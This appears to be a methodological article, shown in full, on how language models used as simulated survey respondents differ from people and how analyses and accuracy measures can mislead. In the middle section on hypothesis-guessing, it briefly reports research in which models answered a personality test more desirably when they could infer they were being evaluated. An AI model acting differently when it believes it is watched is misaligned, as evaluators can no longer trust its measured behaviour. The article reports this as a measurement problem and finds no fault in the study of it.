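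However, they were worse at predicting each person's answers than the answer frequencies of the other respondents. Even a regression trained on 163 real people improved on those frequencies by only 1%. The profiles contained very little information about individuals, and no sampling method can recover information that is missing from the prompt.

### Option order and wording

Some of GPT-3.5's "correct answers" reflected an option's position in the list. When Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options, three of the nine uniform answers did not persist. The model described itself as strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs with the original order and as strongly liberal in 99.3% with the reverse order, picking the last option in both cases. Similarly, it gave a company chairman "a lot of praise" for an accidental benefit in nearly all runs with one order and "no praise" in 96% with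 the other. If the study had used only one order, a tendency to pick the last option would have looked like a unanimous opinion.

An option's label can affect the answer as well as its position, and the two are easy to confuse because "A" normally comes first. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence that labels matter more than positions. One study it cites found that 43 models favoured "A" even when the order of the options was random. Shuffling the options while always labelling the first one "A" would not show whether models were responding to the label or the position.

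The direction of the effect varies. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved a model's average answer by about a fifth of the scale's length, towards whichever options came later. This happened in every demographic subgroup, so the personas did not prevent it. The researchers suggest that the model's small size (3.5 billion parameters) is one reason the effect was so strong.

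*CCD-Bench* (2025) found much less position bias. The 17 models it tested chose among ten responses to each of 2,182 dilemmas, and every type of response appeared in every position about equally often. The association between position and choice was negligible by the usual standard, though the models chose the first option slightly more often. But these figures pool all the models, so one model's preference for early options could have offset another's preference for late ones.

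Suchecki and Florès always listed the answers in the same order, so order effects could have contributed to the concentration they found. Order effects seem unlikely to explain all of it, because the answer their models gave most often, "Quite interested", was neither first nor last in the list.

Models also differ in which words they prefer. People tend to agree with statements regardless of content. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), citing earlier research, puts the effect at around 10%. That study tested models on 37,975 variations of yes-or-no questions. In English, the models leaned towards "no", according to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026). The 2026 paper's own tests on logic problems found some models strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards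 "no". In the Lithuanian audit, 29 of the 37 models agreed with statements slightly more than people did. These results show no general rule, but the choice share of a target phrased as "yes" depends partly on which model answers.

Translating the questionnaire or splitting it into separate requests can also change the results. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave the same 30 personas the questionnaire in Lithuanian and in English, the average rating of a statement differed by 0.26 points, about five times the difference between two identical runs. Splitting the questionnaire into 12 requests, so that the models saw only part of it at a time, changed the scores of all five models tested, and changed those of Llama 4 Maverick by more than a standard deviation on average.

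### Reasoning before the answer

On questions with nothing to calculate, asking a model to reason first seems to do little to narrow or widen its answers. Reasoning could plausibly have narrowed them by leading the model to the same conclusion every time, or widened them by giving each persona a different train of thought.

*What Would GPT Click* (2026) simulated tests in which people click the part of a screen they would try first. GPT-5.2 with reasoning spread its clicks about as widely as an older model without it (normalised entropy of 0.77 versus 0.79) and matched the human pattern only slightly better, though its written feedback could become less varied. In the Lithuanian audit, switching six models from minimal to high reasoning clearly changed the answers of only two, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Overall similarity to people rose for three models and fell for three. Suchecki and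 Florès report that the Pew Research Center likewise found about the same match with real survey participants at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

A reasoning setting does not guarantee that a model will reason. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) asked people and models to judge how likely various conclusions were. At low and medium effort, one reasoning model always produced exactly ten tokens of output and no visible reasoning. At high effort, a small proportion of its replies showed visible reasoning, but repeated answers still hardly varied. Two kinds of persona prompt also produced less variation than there was among people.

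These results fit the earlier suggestion that reasoning makes a model more decisive mainly when it can work out an answer, as in Foster's letter task.

### Do models expect people to be rational, or guess the hypothesis?

A simulated respondent might also be too decisive because the model overestimates how consistently people pursue their interests. *Large language models assume people are more rational than we really are*, a paper cited in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), makes this claim in its title. If a model predicts that everyone will take the gamble with the higher average payoff, telling it to answer as an ordinary person will not make its choices less one-sided.

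But models don't always portray people as rational. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025) asked GPT-4o-mini whether it would buy each of 40 grocery products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the usual price. Among 991 people, demand fell as the price rose. In the simulation, demand rose between very low and moderate prices, then fell.

The likely reason is that the model filled in details that the prompt left open. When the researchers had it complete a sentence about its last purchase of the product, it gave a higher past price if the current price was higher. It also assumed that a cheaper product was closer to its expiry date. Real shoppers' purchase histories do not depend on the price a researcher shows them. Adding demographic details to the prompt helped only partly. Stating other facts, such as competitors' prices, led the model to give them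 more attention than shoppers normally would. Similarly, a few closely related values dominated the European personas' answers.

There is only indirect evidence that models infer a study's hypothesis and answer accordingly. Suchecki and Florès cite research by Salecha and colleagues (2024) in which models gave more socially desirable answers to a personality test when they could infer that they were being evaluated. This shows that the models' answers depended on the situation, but it doesn't show that they had inferred a hypothesis. A famous experiment may also be in a model's training data, as Peng and colleagues suspect is the case for the organ donation experiment.

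In studies with people, researchers hide the design so that participants do not adjust their behaviour to it. Gui and Toubia instead included in the prompt an explanation of how the experiment varied the price, which brought the simulated demand closer to the human results in every model they tested. In their setting, at least, the models' assumptions about unstated circumstances distorted the results more than disclosing the design did.

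## What does a large main effect of respondent type show?

A large main effect of respondent type shows that people and the model chose the target at different rates on the items in the study. It does not show whether the model is more decisive than people or just favors the target more. The size of the effect also depends partly on how the analyst sets up the regression.

### What the coefficients mean

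For an experiment with people, one model and two conditions, the usual logistic regression is:

log-odds of choosing the target = b₀ + b₁·M + b₂·T + b₃·M·T

M is 0 for people and 1 for the model, and T is 0 in the control condition and 1 in the treatment condition. In the invented badge experiment, people chose the target 50% of the time without the badge and 65% with it, while the model chose it 80% and 95% of the time. In log-odds, those shares are 0, 0.62, 1.39 and 2.94, which give these coefficients:

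| Coefficient | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | 0 | People's log-odds without the badge |
| b₁ | 1.39 | Gap between model and people without the badge |
| b₂ | 0.62 | Effect of the badge on people |
| b₃ | 0.94 | Effect of the badge on the model (1.56) minus its effect on people (0.62) |

The badge experiment has no interaction in percentage points, but it has one in log-odds, since b₃ is well above zero.

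With this 0/1 coding, often called dummy coding, b₁ is the gap in the control condition only, so it is not a main effect in the sense of an average over conditions. Duke Global Health's *Core Guide Dummy and Effect Coding* (2020) gives a similar example of a health programme that can subsidise a diagnostic test, a drug, both or neither. With dummy coding, the coefficient for the test subsidy is that subsidy's effect when the drug is not subsidised.

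Other codings fit the data equally well but change the coefficient for respondent type:

| Coding | Coefficient for respondent type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Control = 0, treatment = 1 | 1.39 | Gap without the badge |
| Treatment = 0, control = 1 | 2.33 | Gap with the badge |
| Both factors −½ and +½ | 1.86 | Average of the two gaps |
| Both factors −1 and +1 | 0.93 | Half the average gap |

A gap of 1.39 means that the model's odds of choosing the target are 4 times people's, and a gap of 2.33 means they are about 10 times people's. From the same data, one analyst could report 1.39 as the main effect of respondent type and another could report 2.33.

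A main effect can even disappear this way. *How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models* (2018) simulates a factor that makes no difference in one condition and a difference of 20 in the other. Dummy coding, the default in the statistics program R, gives the factor a coefficient of 0 if the first condition is the baseline. Coding the levels as 1 and −1 gives −5, half the average difference of −10.

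Coding affects the main effects in this way only when the regression includes an interaction. Leaving the interaction out removes the ambiguity but forces the gap between people and the model to be the same in both conditions. It is better to keep the interaction, choose a coding whose levels sum to zero, and also report the gap in each condition. As *Using R formulae to test for main effects* (2014) explains, the main effect is then an average that weights every condition equally, however much data each contributed.

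### A baseline shift or a higher scale?

Coding cannot resolve a second ambiguity. Suppose a model's choices depend on people's choices in this way:

model's log-odds = a + k × people's log-odds

Here a is the baseline shift, and k is the model's scale relative to people's. If a is 0 and k is above 1, the model's choices lean the same way as people's, but more strongly. If k is 1 and a is above 0, its choices are as consistent as people's but shifted toward the target.

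Suppose people choose the target 60%, 65% and 70% of the time on three items. One model multiplies their log-odds by 4, and another adds 1.69 to them. On a fourth item, most people reject the target.

| Item | People | Log-odds × 4 | Log-odds + 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 83.5% | 89.0% |
| 2 | 65% | 92.2% | 91.0% |
| 3 | 70% | 96.7% | 92.7% |
| Average of items 1–3 | 65% | 90.8% | 90.9% |
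| 4 | 40% | 16.5% | 78.3% |

On the first three items, both models choose the target about 91% of the time, so both have a main effect of about 26 percentage points. Their rates differ by at most 5.5 points on any single item, a difference that a researcher with a hundred calls per item could easily miss.

The two models differ by more than 60 points on the fourth item. The first exaggerates people's dislike of the target, while the second chooses the target most of the time. A company testing a new product with the first model would probably drop the product, and one using the second would probably launch it, although people's opinion of the product is the same in both cases.

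Researchers can therefore distinguish decisiveness from a bias towards the target only if they include items on which people reject the target. A study that tests only nudges that work, or products people already like, will usually have no such items.

The badge experiment has too few conditions to separate the two explanations fully. The gap of 1.39 without the badge must be a shift, because people were evenly split there. But the badge's effect on the model is 2.5 times its effect on people, and the choice shares can't show whether this is because the model's scale is 2.5 times that of people or because the model puts more weight on badges.

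### The same problem in research on human choices

Researchers who study choices between products ran into this problem long before language models. They usually assume that a person chooses the option with the highest value, where the value has a part that depends on measured features, such as price, and a random part. For a choice between two options, the difference in value is:

difference in value = α₀ + α₁x + σε

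Here x is the difference in some feature, α₁ is how much the person cares about it, ε is random noise of a fixed size, and σ makes the noise larger or smaller. The person chooses the first option when the result is positive. Logistic regression cannot estimate α₁ and σ separately, only their ratio:

coefficient of x = α₁/σ

Halving the noise doubles every coefficient, just as doubling the strength of every preference would.

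Even if two groups value every feature identically, their coefficients will differ when one group chooses more erratically. Swait and Louviere (1993) warned in *The Role of the Scale Parameter* that few marketing researchers recognised this. They proposed a test of whether two sets of coefficients differ only by a common factor. The test works with standard software.

*Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) examines promotions among 301 male and 177 female biochemists. In an ordinary analysis, each extra article raised a man's odds of promotion by about 8% and a woman's by about 4%. That looks like discrimination, but every other coefficient was also smaller for women. When Allison allowed the amount of noise to differ between the sexes, the estimated noise was 26% lower for men, and the data no longer gave clear evidence that any underlying effect differed.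 This doesn't prove the effects were equal. No analysis can freely estimate both the noise and all the underlying effects in each group, so the researcher has to assume at least one effect is the same for both.

Allison also noted that a difference in noise can change the size of a coefficient but cannot reverse its sign. If people avoid a feature and a model favors it, their preferences must differ.

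The "noise" in such an equation covers everything that affects the choice but is missing from the analysis. Hess and Train (2017) explain that people who are strongly influenced by these factors have small coefficients for the features the analyst measured. This may be one reason language models often have large coefficients. A human shopper might remember an advert or be in a hurry, while a simulated shopper has only its prompt and what it learned in training.

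Despite the warnings, some published papers still misread coefficients in this way. Davis, Burton and Kragt list examples in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*.

In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long outdated, each play an immigration officer and choose between two applicants 10,000 times. They compared the models' coefficients with those of Americans who had done the same task in an earlier study. The table shows six of the roughly forty coefficients.

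| Feature of the applicant | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male rather than female | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.52 |
| College degree rather than no schooling | 0.92 | 2.22 | 2.41 |
| Doctor rather than janitor | 0.74 | 1.95 | 2.68 |
| Has a job contract rather than will look for work | 0.61 | 2.37 | 4.39 |
| Has no plans to work rather than will look for work | −0.86 | −0.94 | −1.40 |
| From Iraq rather than India | −0.63 | −0.09 | 0.36 |

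If GPT-3.5 differed from people only in scale, its coefficients would all be the same multiple of theirs. The multiple is about 2.5 for the first three features, but 3.9 for a job contract and 1.1 for having no plans to work. GPT-4 preferred applicants from Iraq to applicants from India, the reverse of people's preference, which a difference in scale cannot explain. Mao and Zhao conclude that the models' decisions closely resemble people's, which is true of the direction of most effects but not of how much each feature matters.

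Comparing ratios of coefficients avoids the scale problem, because the noise cancels out. Economists use such a ratio to estimate what someone would pay for a feature, dividing the feature's coefficient by the coefficient of price, and *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) applies this method to language models. In Mao and Zhao's data, people give being a doctor 0.80 times as much weight as having a degree. The ratio is 0.88 for GPT-3.5 and 1.11 for GPT-4, so these trade-offs are fairly similar. For a job contract, the ratio is 0.66 for people, 1.07 for GPT-3.5 and 1.82 for GPT-4, so GPT-4 gave the contract much more weight, relative to education, than people did.

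### How to tell a shift from a scale

The simplest check is to swap the target, the product that carries the badge. If a shop puts the badge on coffee maker A in half the trials and on B in the other half, a fixed preference for A can't be mistaken for a preference for badges. Suppose a model chooses A 95% of the time when A has the badge and 80% of the time when B has it. The log-odds of choosing A are 2.94 and 1.39. Half their sum, 2.17, is the model's preference for A, and half their difference, 0.78, is the effect of the badge. A researcher who always put the badge on A would have reported that the model chose the target 95% of the time, but averaged over both versions it did so only 57.5% of the time. Halimeh and colleagues used this kind of balancing in their simulated grocery shop.

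Researchers should swap the positions of the options too, since both people and models can favour one side. In *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates*, one person had to click the box that seemed redder in each of 7,000 pairs. The redder box appeared equally often in each position, but the person chose one position about 60% of the time, perhaps because one eye was dominant or the mouse moved more easily in that direction.

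A *neutral control* has no cue and, ideally, two options that people choose equally often, so a higher scale alone cannot make the model favour the target. However, if the split comes from two groups with firm opposite preferences, a model that imitates the slightly larger group will look biased. Giving the model two identical products with different labels avoids this problem, but it tests only for a bias towards a label or position.

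With enough items, researchers can plot the model's log-odds against people's, one point per item. The slope of the best-fitting line estimates k. The intercept estimates a, and is the line's height where people's log-odds are zero. In the invented example, the first model's points lie on a line with slope 4 and intercept 0, and the second model's lie on a line with slope 1 and intercept 1.69. Points far from the line are items on which the model's preferences differ from people's in some other way.

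The plot can be misleading when few people answered each item, because random error in their choice shares spreads the points out horizontally and flattens the line. With 30 people per item and only the first three items, the first model's slope of 4 would typically shrink to about 1, and the intercept would rise to nearly 2. The model would wrongly appear to have a strong bias towards the target and no extra decisiveness. Adding the fourth item would bring the typical slope back up to about 2.7, because it greatly widens the range of human answers. With 1,000 people per item, the slope would be close to 3.7 even without the fourth item.

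Unanimous answers are also a problem because a choice share of 100% has infinite log-odds. Researchers can fit the line to the raw counts instead of the plotted points. They can also read the model's probabilities directly, as Sun and Zhang do, if the developer makes them available.

A slope above 1 also does not prove that the model is more consistent than an individual person. Allison distinguishes a feature's effect on one person from its effect on the average of a population. The second effect is smaller when people differ in ways the analysis leaves out. The plot compares the model with a group of people, so disagreement within the group also makes the line steeper.

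### Thousands of calls to one model

Suppose a model chooses a product in 50% of 10,000 calls without a badge and in 51.5% of 10,000 calls with one. The difference is statistically significant by an ordinary test (p is about 0.03), although it would hardly matter to anyone. The result is valid for that model and those two prompts, but the large number of calls doesn't show whether it holds for other products, wordings, models or people.

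*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists this among the common threats to research with language models. It describes a researcher who analyses 1,000 replies from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants, which makes the confidence intervals far too narrow.

Sun and Zhang's method makes the error easy to see. If a researcher reads the probabilities from the model, there is no sampling error, so even a difference of a hundredth of a percentage point between two prompts is certain. The method estimates the model's choices more efficiently, but Sun and Zhang treat those choices as the truth to predict and don't test whether real shoppers would choose the same way.

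What limits most conclusions is the number of items. If the model's choice share varies from item to item with a standard deviation of τ, and the researcher makes n calls for each of J items, the uncertainty in the average share is:

standard error = √(τ²/J + p(1−p)/(J·n))

More calls per item shrink only the second part. Suppose p is 80%, τ is 10 points, and the researcher makes 10,000 calls. Using 10 items with 1,000 calls each gives a standard error of about 3.2 points, while 1,000 items with 10 calls each gives about 0.5 points. Treating all calls as independent would give 0.4 points for both designs.

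In psychology, the *fixed-effect fallacy* is the mistake of treating a few chosen items as if they were the whole population. *Can We Count on LLMs?* demonstrates it with GPT-4 on tasks such as counting how often something appears in a list. Accuracy varied with the wording of the question, the length of the list and what the model had to count, by far more than chance variation between calls could explain.

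*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that when a researcher makes only one call per prompt, random variation between two replies may be mistaken for an effect of the prompt. Repeated calls help measure this variation, as long as the analysis does not count them as extra participants.

One solution is to group the model replies when calculating standard errors. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) collected 200 replies per model to each short description of a person or situation, and grouped them by description. It grouped the human ratings by person, as each person rated up to eight descriptions.

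Another solution is a mixed model, a regression that treats the items and respondents as samples from larger populations. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends allowing the effect of a condition to vary between items when each item appears in more than one condition. It also recommends comparing people and models, or two models, item by item, so that differences in item difficulty cancel out. Even then, standardised effect sizes can exaggerate a gap because they divide a difference by the spread of the answers. The same difference gives twice the effect size if the spread is half as large.

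*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* studies conditional sentences using a regression that gives each person, each language model and each item its own starting level. Removing the starting levels for either respondents or items made the fit much worse. The loss was greater for items, so an analysis that ignored differences between items would have missed a large source of variation.

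Models need the same treatment as items if the conclusion is about language models in general. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) found that different models gave very different answers to newly written items. A researcher who tests one model can draw conclusions only about that model. Testing five versions from the same developer is better, but they may share much of their training and so provide less information than five unrelated models.

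The researcher's decisions also add variation. *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models* compared human data with 252 versions of a simulated sample, which varied in the model, sampling settings, prompt format and other choices. Rerunning one version cannot show how much the answer would change under another.

### Did the messages persuade the agents?

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, report large main effects of respondent type that are easy to misread. They compared 1,129 American adults with two kinds of AI respondent. Each of 1,129 "simulated" agents had the traits of one of these adults, while 1,200 "synthetic" agents had profiles that a program assembled from lists of jobs, hobbies, climate change views and other details.

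All respondents received a message meant to make their behaviour more environmentally friendly. Some read a fixed text, and the others talked to a chatbot for up to five rounds. Each message used one of four strategies, such as appealing to moral values or asking respondents to imagine their future selves.

Respondents then chose from six sustainable and six ordinary products. Simulated agents scored 1.02 higher than people on sustainable choice, and synthetic agents scored 0.83 higher. Proportions between 0 and 1 can't differ by 1.02, so the score was probably something like a number of products.

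The gap between agents and people doesn't show that the messages persuaded the agents more. Respondents did the product task only once, after the message, and every group received a message, so the agents could have preferred the sustainable products before the message. Across people and agents together, both versions of the chatbot led to lower scores than the fixed text, by 0.21 and 0.23.

Other questions came both before and after the message, and the agents clearly changed their answers to these more. The table gives the changes on a scale from 0 to 100.

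| Outcome | People | Simulated agents | Synthetic agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to act sustainably | +0.7 | +10.7 | +18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption | +1.7 | +13.9 | +24.6 |
| Support for climate policy | +1.4 | +5.0 | +10.1 |
| Reported use of single-use plastic | +0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

The synthetic agents' intentions started slightly below people's (67 compared with 71) and ended well above them (84 compared with 72, after statistical adjustment), so a constant baseline shift cannot explain these results. However, no group answered twice without receiving a message, so we can't tell whether the content persuaded the agents or whether they gave greener answers because the questions and the conversation made such answers seem expected.

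The last row supports the second explanation. A short conversation cannot change how much plastic someone has already used, so the answers should not have moved in either direction. People's answers hardly changed, but the agents' fell by about a fifth of the scale. Doudkin and colleagues suspect a bias towards socially desirable answers, which makes sense if a lower score means less plastic use. However, they also describe the lower scores as less environmentally friendly behaviour, so the direction of the scale is not entirely clear.

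The main regressions include terms for respondent type and message type but no interaction between them. This forces the chatbot's estimated advantage over a fixed text to be the same for people and agents, although whether it is the same is one of the things a researcher would want to test. About two thirds of the respondents were agents, so the combined estimate mostly describes them. For sustainable consumption, the chatbot that did not ask about the user's life had an advantage of 0.24 over the text in the combined data, but only 0.07 in a separate analysis of people.

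Doudkin and colleagues also tested whether the strategies that worked best on agents worked best on people, which matters most to anyone using agents to choose a strategy. They report that the agents followed the same general trends as people but exaggerated them. Yet the correlations between people's and synthetic agents' scores after the messages were strongly negative, at −0.91 for climate policy and −0.89 for belief in climate change. Neither was statistically significant, because each correlation compares just four averages, one per strategy. Adding thousands more agents would not help much, since there would still be only four strategies.

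## When does a shifted baseline pass for accurate prediction?

When most people choose the target, a simulation that chooses it too often can score higher than one that chooses it as often as people do. This is because the most common measure of accuracy gives higher scores to simulations that choose the popular option more often.

### Why overshooting pays

The *hit rate* is the share of individual human choices that a simulation predicts correctly. Suppose 70% of people choose the target, and a simulator chooses it with probability q but has no idea which people will. A prediction is correct when the person and the simulator both choose the target, or when neither does:

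hit rate = 0.70 × q + 0.30 × (1 − q) = 0.30 + 0.40 × q

| Simulator | Hit rate | Error in choice share | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the target 70% of the time, at random | 58% | 0 points | 0.21 |
| Chooses the target 95% of the time, at random | 68% | 25 points | 0.27 |
| Always chooses the target | 70% | 30 points | 0.30 |

The simulator with the correct choice share has the lowest hit rate. Each 10-point increase in choice share raises the hit rate by 4 points, even though the simulator has no more information about any individual.

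The Brier score reverses the ranking. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability, here q, and the outcome, which is 1 if the person chose the target and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% for everyone would score 0.25, so always choosing the target scores worse than having no preference. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities.

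Overshooting raises the hit rate only if most people choose the target. If 30% of people chose it, the hit rate would be 0.70 − 0.40 × q, where q is the simulator's rate of choosing the target, and every extra choice of the target would lower it. So overshooting helps a simulator in studies of effective nudges or well-liked products, and it helps equally whether the extra choices come from a baseline shift or from a higher scale.

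A simulator with some information about individuals can do better without overshooting, but it needs quite a lot. If it keeps the correct 70% share, its hit rate is 58% plus 42 percentage points times the correlation between its choices and people's, so that correlation must exceed 0.29 for it to beat a simulator that always chooses the target. In the European survey that Suchecki and Florès used, Gemini's answers correlated with the real participants' at 0.28, though those questions had more than two possible answers.

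### Matching majorities and rankings

Some researchers use an even more lenient measure, counting how often the simulation's most popular option is also people's. If people choose the target 55%, 65% and 90% of the time in three tasks, a simulator that always chooses the target matches the majority in all three, although its choice shares are wrong by 45, 35 and 10 percentage points.

Correlation across items does not detect a constant shift in choice shares. Suppose people choose the target 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of the time under four promotions, and a simulator chooses it 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% of the time. The correlation is 1 because it measures each share relative to its own group's average, so the simulator's constant 25-point overestimate cancels out. Yet under the first promotion, the simulator usually chooses the target, while most people do not.

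A high correlation can still reflect real knowledge. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used a language model and people's answers from 2025 to predict the average answers to new questions in 2026. Across 22 questions, the rank correlation between the model's predicted averages and the actual ones was 0.71. It was 0.22 for a baseline that copied the most similarly worded old question, and 0.19 for one that averaged the old questions on the same theme. But copying the most similar question was better than the model at predicting which questions would divide people most.

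One question in that study also shows how a prediction can miss a change in the average answer. The 2025 survey had asked whether people's windows had been open in the past 24 hours, and every simulated respondent repeated the 2025 answer of the person it simulated. The predicted average was therefore 0.36, the same as in 2025, but the actual new average was 0.62.

### Can a model predict you better than another person can?

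In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked 2,907 Americans to read pairs of life stories and say which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories covered work, family, hobbies and death, and the researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death. GPT-5.4 did the same task in the role of an adult American.

Two people who saw the same pair of stories chose the same life 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first. (The paper reports these as correlations of 0.22, 0.33 and 0.36.) So the model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

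That sounds remarkable, but another person is a weak opponent. When 70% of people prefer one life, a randomly chosen person is exactly like the simulator that picks the target 70% of the time, and agrees with a second person 58% of the time. Someone who simply guesses the majority's choice is right 70% of the time. In general, if a share p of people, more than half, prefer one life, guessing the majority beats asking another person by:

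p − [p² + (1−p)²] = (2p − 1)(1 − p)

This is positive unless people are split exactly evenly or all agree. Another person's individual tastes and occasional careless answers don't help predict somebody else's choices.

Abdel Haq and colleagues warn against concluding that the model knows people better than they know themselves. To separate the explanations, they showed people one of the pairs again about four weeks later. People made the same choice 74% of the time. The researchers interpret this as people answering at random 30% of the time and following a stable preference otherwise. They estimate that 80% of people truly prefer the more popular life in an average pair, and that random answers reduce the observed share to 71%.

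On those estimates, always guessing the majority's preference correctly would predict 71% of choices, and knowing each person's stable preference would predict 85%. GPT-5.4 came close to the first figure. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that it correctly inferred the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when answering directly and 92% when reasoning. Their calculation treats the remaining pairs as coin flips, so the model would have matched the majority in about 93% and 96% of pairs, respectively.

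A much cruder method than GPT-5.4 could also have predicted people's choices better than another person's answers did. A rule that always gave the same answer to the same pair would need to side with the majority only about 76% of the time to do this, if its mistakes were unrelated to the size of the majority. A better baseline for GPT-5.4 would therefore be a simple rule, such as choosing the longer life unless the other one is much richer.

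Telling GPT-5.4 about each person hardly improved its predictions of that person's choices. When it had the person's age, gender, family situation and answers to eight attitude questions, the correlation between its choices and the person's rose from 0.33 to 0.36 for direct answers and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 for reasoned ones. The details changed the model's choices without making them more like the individual's.

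### The case for estimating average preferences

Abdel Haq and colleagues' main aim was to learn how much income people would give up for a longer life or an easier job, rather than to predict individuals. They argue that a respondent with little noise can help estimate such trade-offs. These are ratios of coefficients, so the effect of random answers cancels out.

The direct answers support this argument fairly well. Relative to income, GPT-5.4 valued longevity 44% more than people did and avoiding hardship at work 32% less. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the interval for longevity runs from about no difference to almost double the human value. GPT-5.4's values for the 28 basic life stories also tracked the human values closely, with a slope of 1.00 and an R² of 0.84. The human results were unpublished when GPT-5.4 made its choices, so it could not have memorised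 them.

The researchers propose using such answers to pilot surveys, to add precision to human data, and perhaps to study people who left writings but can no longer answer questions. They see the model as a complement to human respondents and say its credibility depends on checks against human data.

However, a model that follows the majority gets the trade-offs right only if it exaggerates the importance of every attribute equally. GPT-5.4 predicted more individual choices correctly with reasoning than without it, but with reasoning it valued longevity 126% more than people did, a statistically significant gap. A researcher who chose the version that predicted more choices would have gotten the worse estimate of what people care about.

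### Attributes, profiles and individuals

In the September 2026 conjoint study by Hung and colleagues, simulated respondents matched people better on separate attributes than on whole profiles or individual choices, but the tests at the three levels differed in difficulty.

All five models passed both attribute-level tests in all 13 experimental set-ups, but these tests were easy to pass. One required a Hellinger distance below 0.3, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Suppose half the candidates are women, and being female raises a profile's chance of selection by 5 points, a typical effect in conjoint research. Women then make up 52.5% of the chosen candidates. A respondent who flipped a coin every time would pass with a distance of about 0.02, and one who always chose a woman over a man would also pass, with a distance of about 0.17.

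The other test required a high correlation between human and simulated shares across all levels of all attributes. Choosing by coin flip could pass this test too, because each level of a two-level attribute appears in roughly half of the chosen profiles, and each level of a ten-level attribute in roughly a tenth, almost regardless of who chooses.

Hung and colleagues compared whole profiles using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one set of choices would have to change to match the other. All the models failed this test in the studies of climate agreements, immigration and housing. They all passed in a study of climate migration, and the results for two studies of political candidates depended on the model and temperature. A pass is weak evidence, because with so many possible profiles the test can miss real differences.

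No model passed the test for individual choices in any study where the researchers could run it. Passing required a score of 0.7 on weighted F1, a measure related to the hit rate that counts both false alarms and misses for each option. That threshold may be close to the best anyone could do, since people in the life-story study repeated their own earlier choices only 74% of the time. The failures are good evidence against replacing individuals one for one with models, but they do not show that the models' predictions contained no information about those individuals.

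The models also often got the size of an attribute's effect wrong. All six studies were already public, so the models may have learned some of the results in training. Hung and colleagues therefore regard even the good matches as an upper limit on performance.

### Baselines that ignore the question

In the Korean noodle experiment, Moon and colleagues compared ten models with baselines that any useful simulation should beat. The *pooled baseline* combines people's answers under all 12 promotions and predicts the resulting distribution for every promotion. The *average-only baseline* uses people's average answer under each promotion and predicts that everyone gives it.

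No model beat the pooled baseline at predicting how many packs people would buy. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers, in packs.

| Predictor | Distance |
|---|---|
| Pooled baseline | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 1.47 |
| Average-only baseline | 2.67 |
| Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B, the worst model | 3.16 |

Gemini's predictions also tracked the changes from promotion to promotion best, with a correlation of 0.77. Judged by correlation alone, Gemini would rank above the pooled baseline, whose correlation was zero, but its average quantity was off by 1.4 packs per promotion, compared with 0.6 for the baseline.

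The pooled baseline also beat the models at predicting whether people would buy any noodles, with an average error of 1.3 percentage points compared with 2.3 for the best model. Four models always answered yes, which would still give a hit rate of about 95%.

Brand choice was the exception. The pooled baseline missed the brand shares by 18 points on average, and seven models did better. But the prompt included each respondent's own stated preferences, such as 50% for Shin Ramyun, 30% for Samyang and 20% for Jin. A model could do well by following those figures and slightly raising the share of the brand on promotion, so a fair baseline would do the same.

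The baseline in the noodle experiment was also hard to beat. It ignored the promotions, but these changed people's answers only modestly, and it came from the same 52 people whose answers it had to predict. A language model might compare better in experiments where the conditions change answers more.

Simple predictors have done well in larger surveys too. In *PrivacySIM* (2026), which simulates people's privacy decisions, the best model scored 40.4%, lower than the 48.8% scored by always predicting the most common answer to each question. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), the most common answer was right 47% of the time, while the best language model was right 52.1% of the time and a statistical model trained on the survey 58%.

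*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four models with a table that predicts a person's answer from demographic details. On the American General Social Survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and no model beat it. On the World Values Survey, the models were 14 to 22 points worse than the table. Proper scoring rules led to the same conclusion, so the models' poor results were not due to using hit rate as the measure.

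### What the prompt gives away

A simulation can also look impressive because the prompt nearly contains the answer. Someone who agrees that an automated car would be enjoyable will probably say they intend to use one, and predicting this takes little knowledge of people.

In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) tested how far such similarities could explain a model's success. In October 2026, they gave three language models 20%, 50% or 80% of a person's survey answers and asked them to predict the rest. For each remaining question, their baselines chose the answer closest in meaning to one the person had already given. They measured closeness using *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

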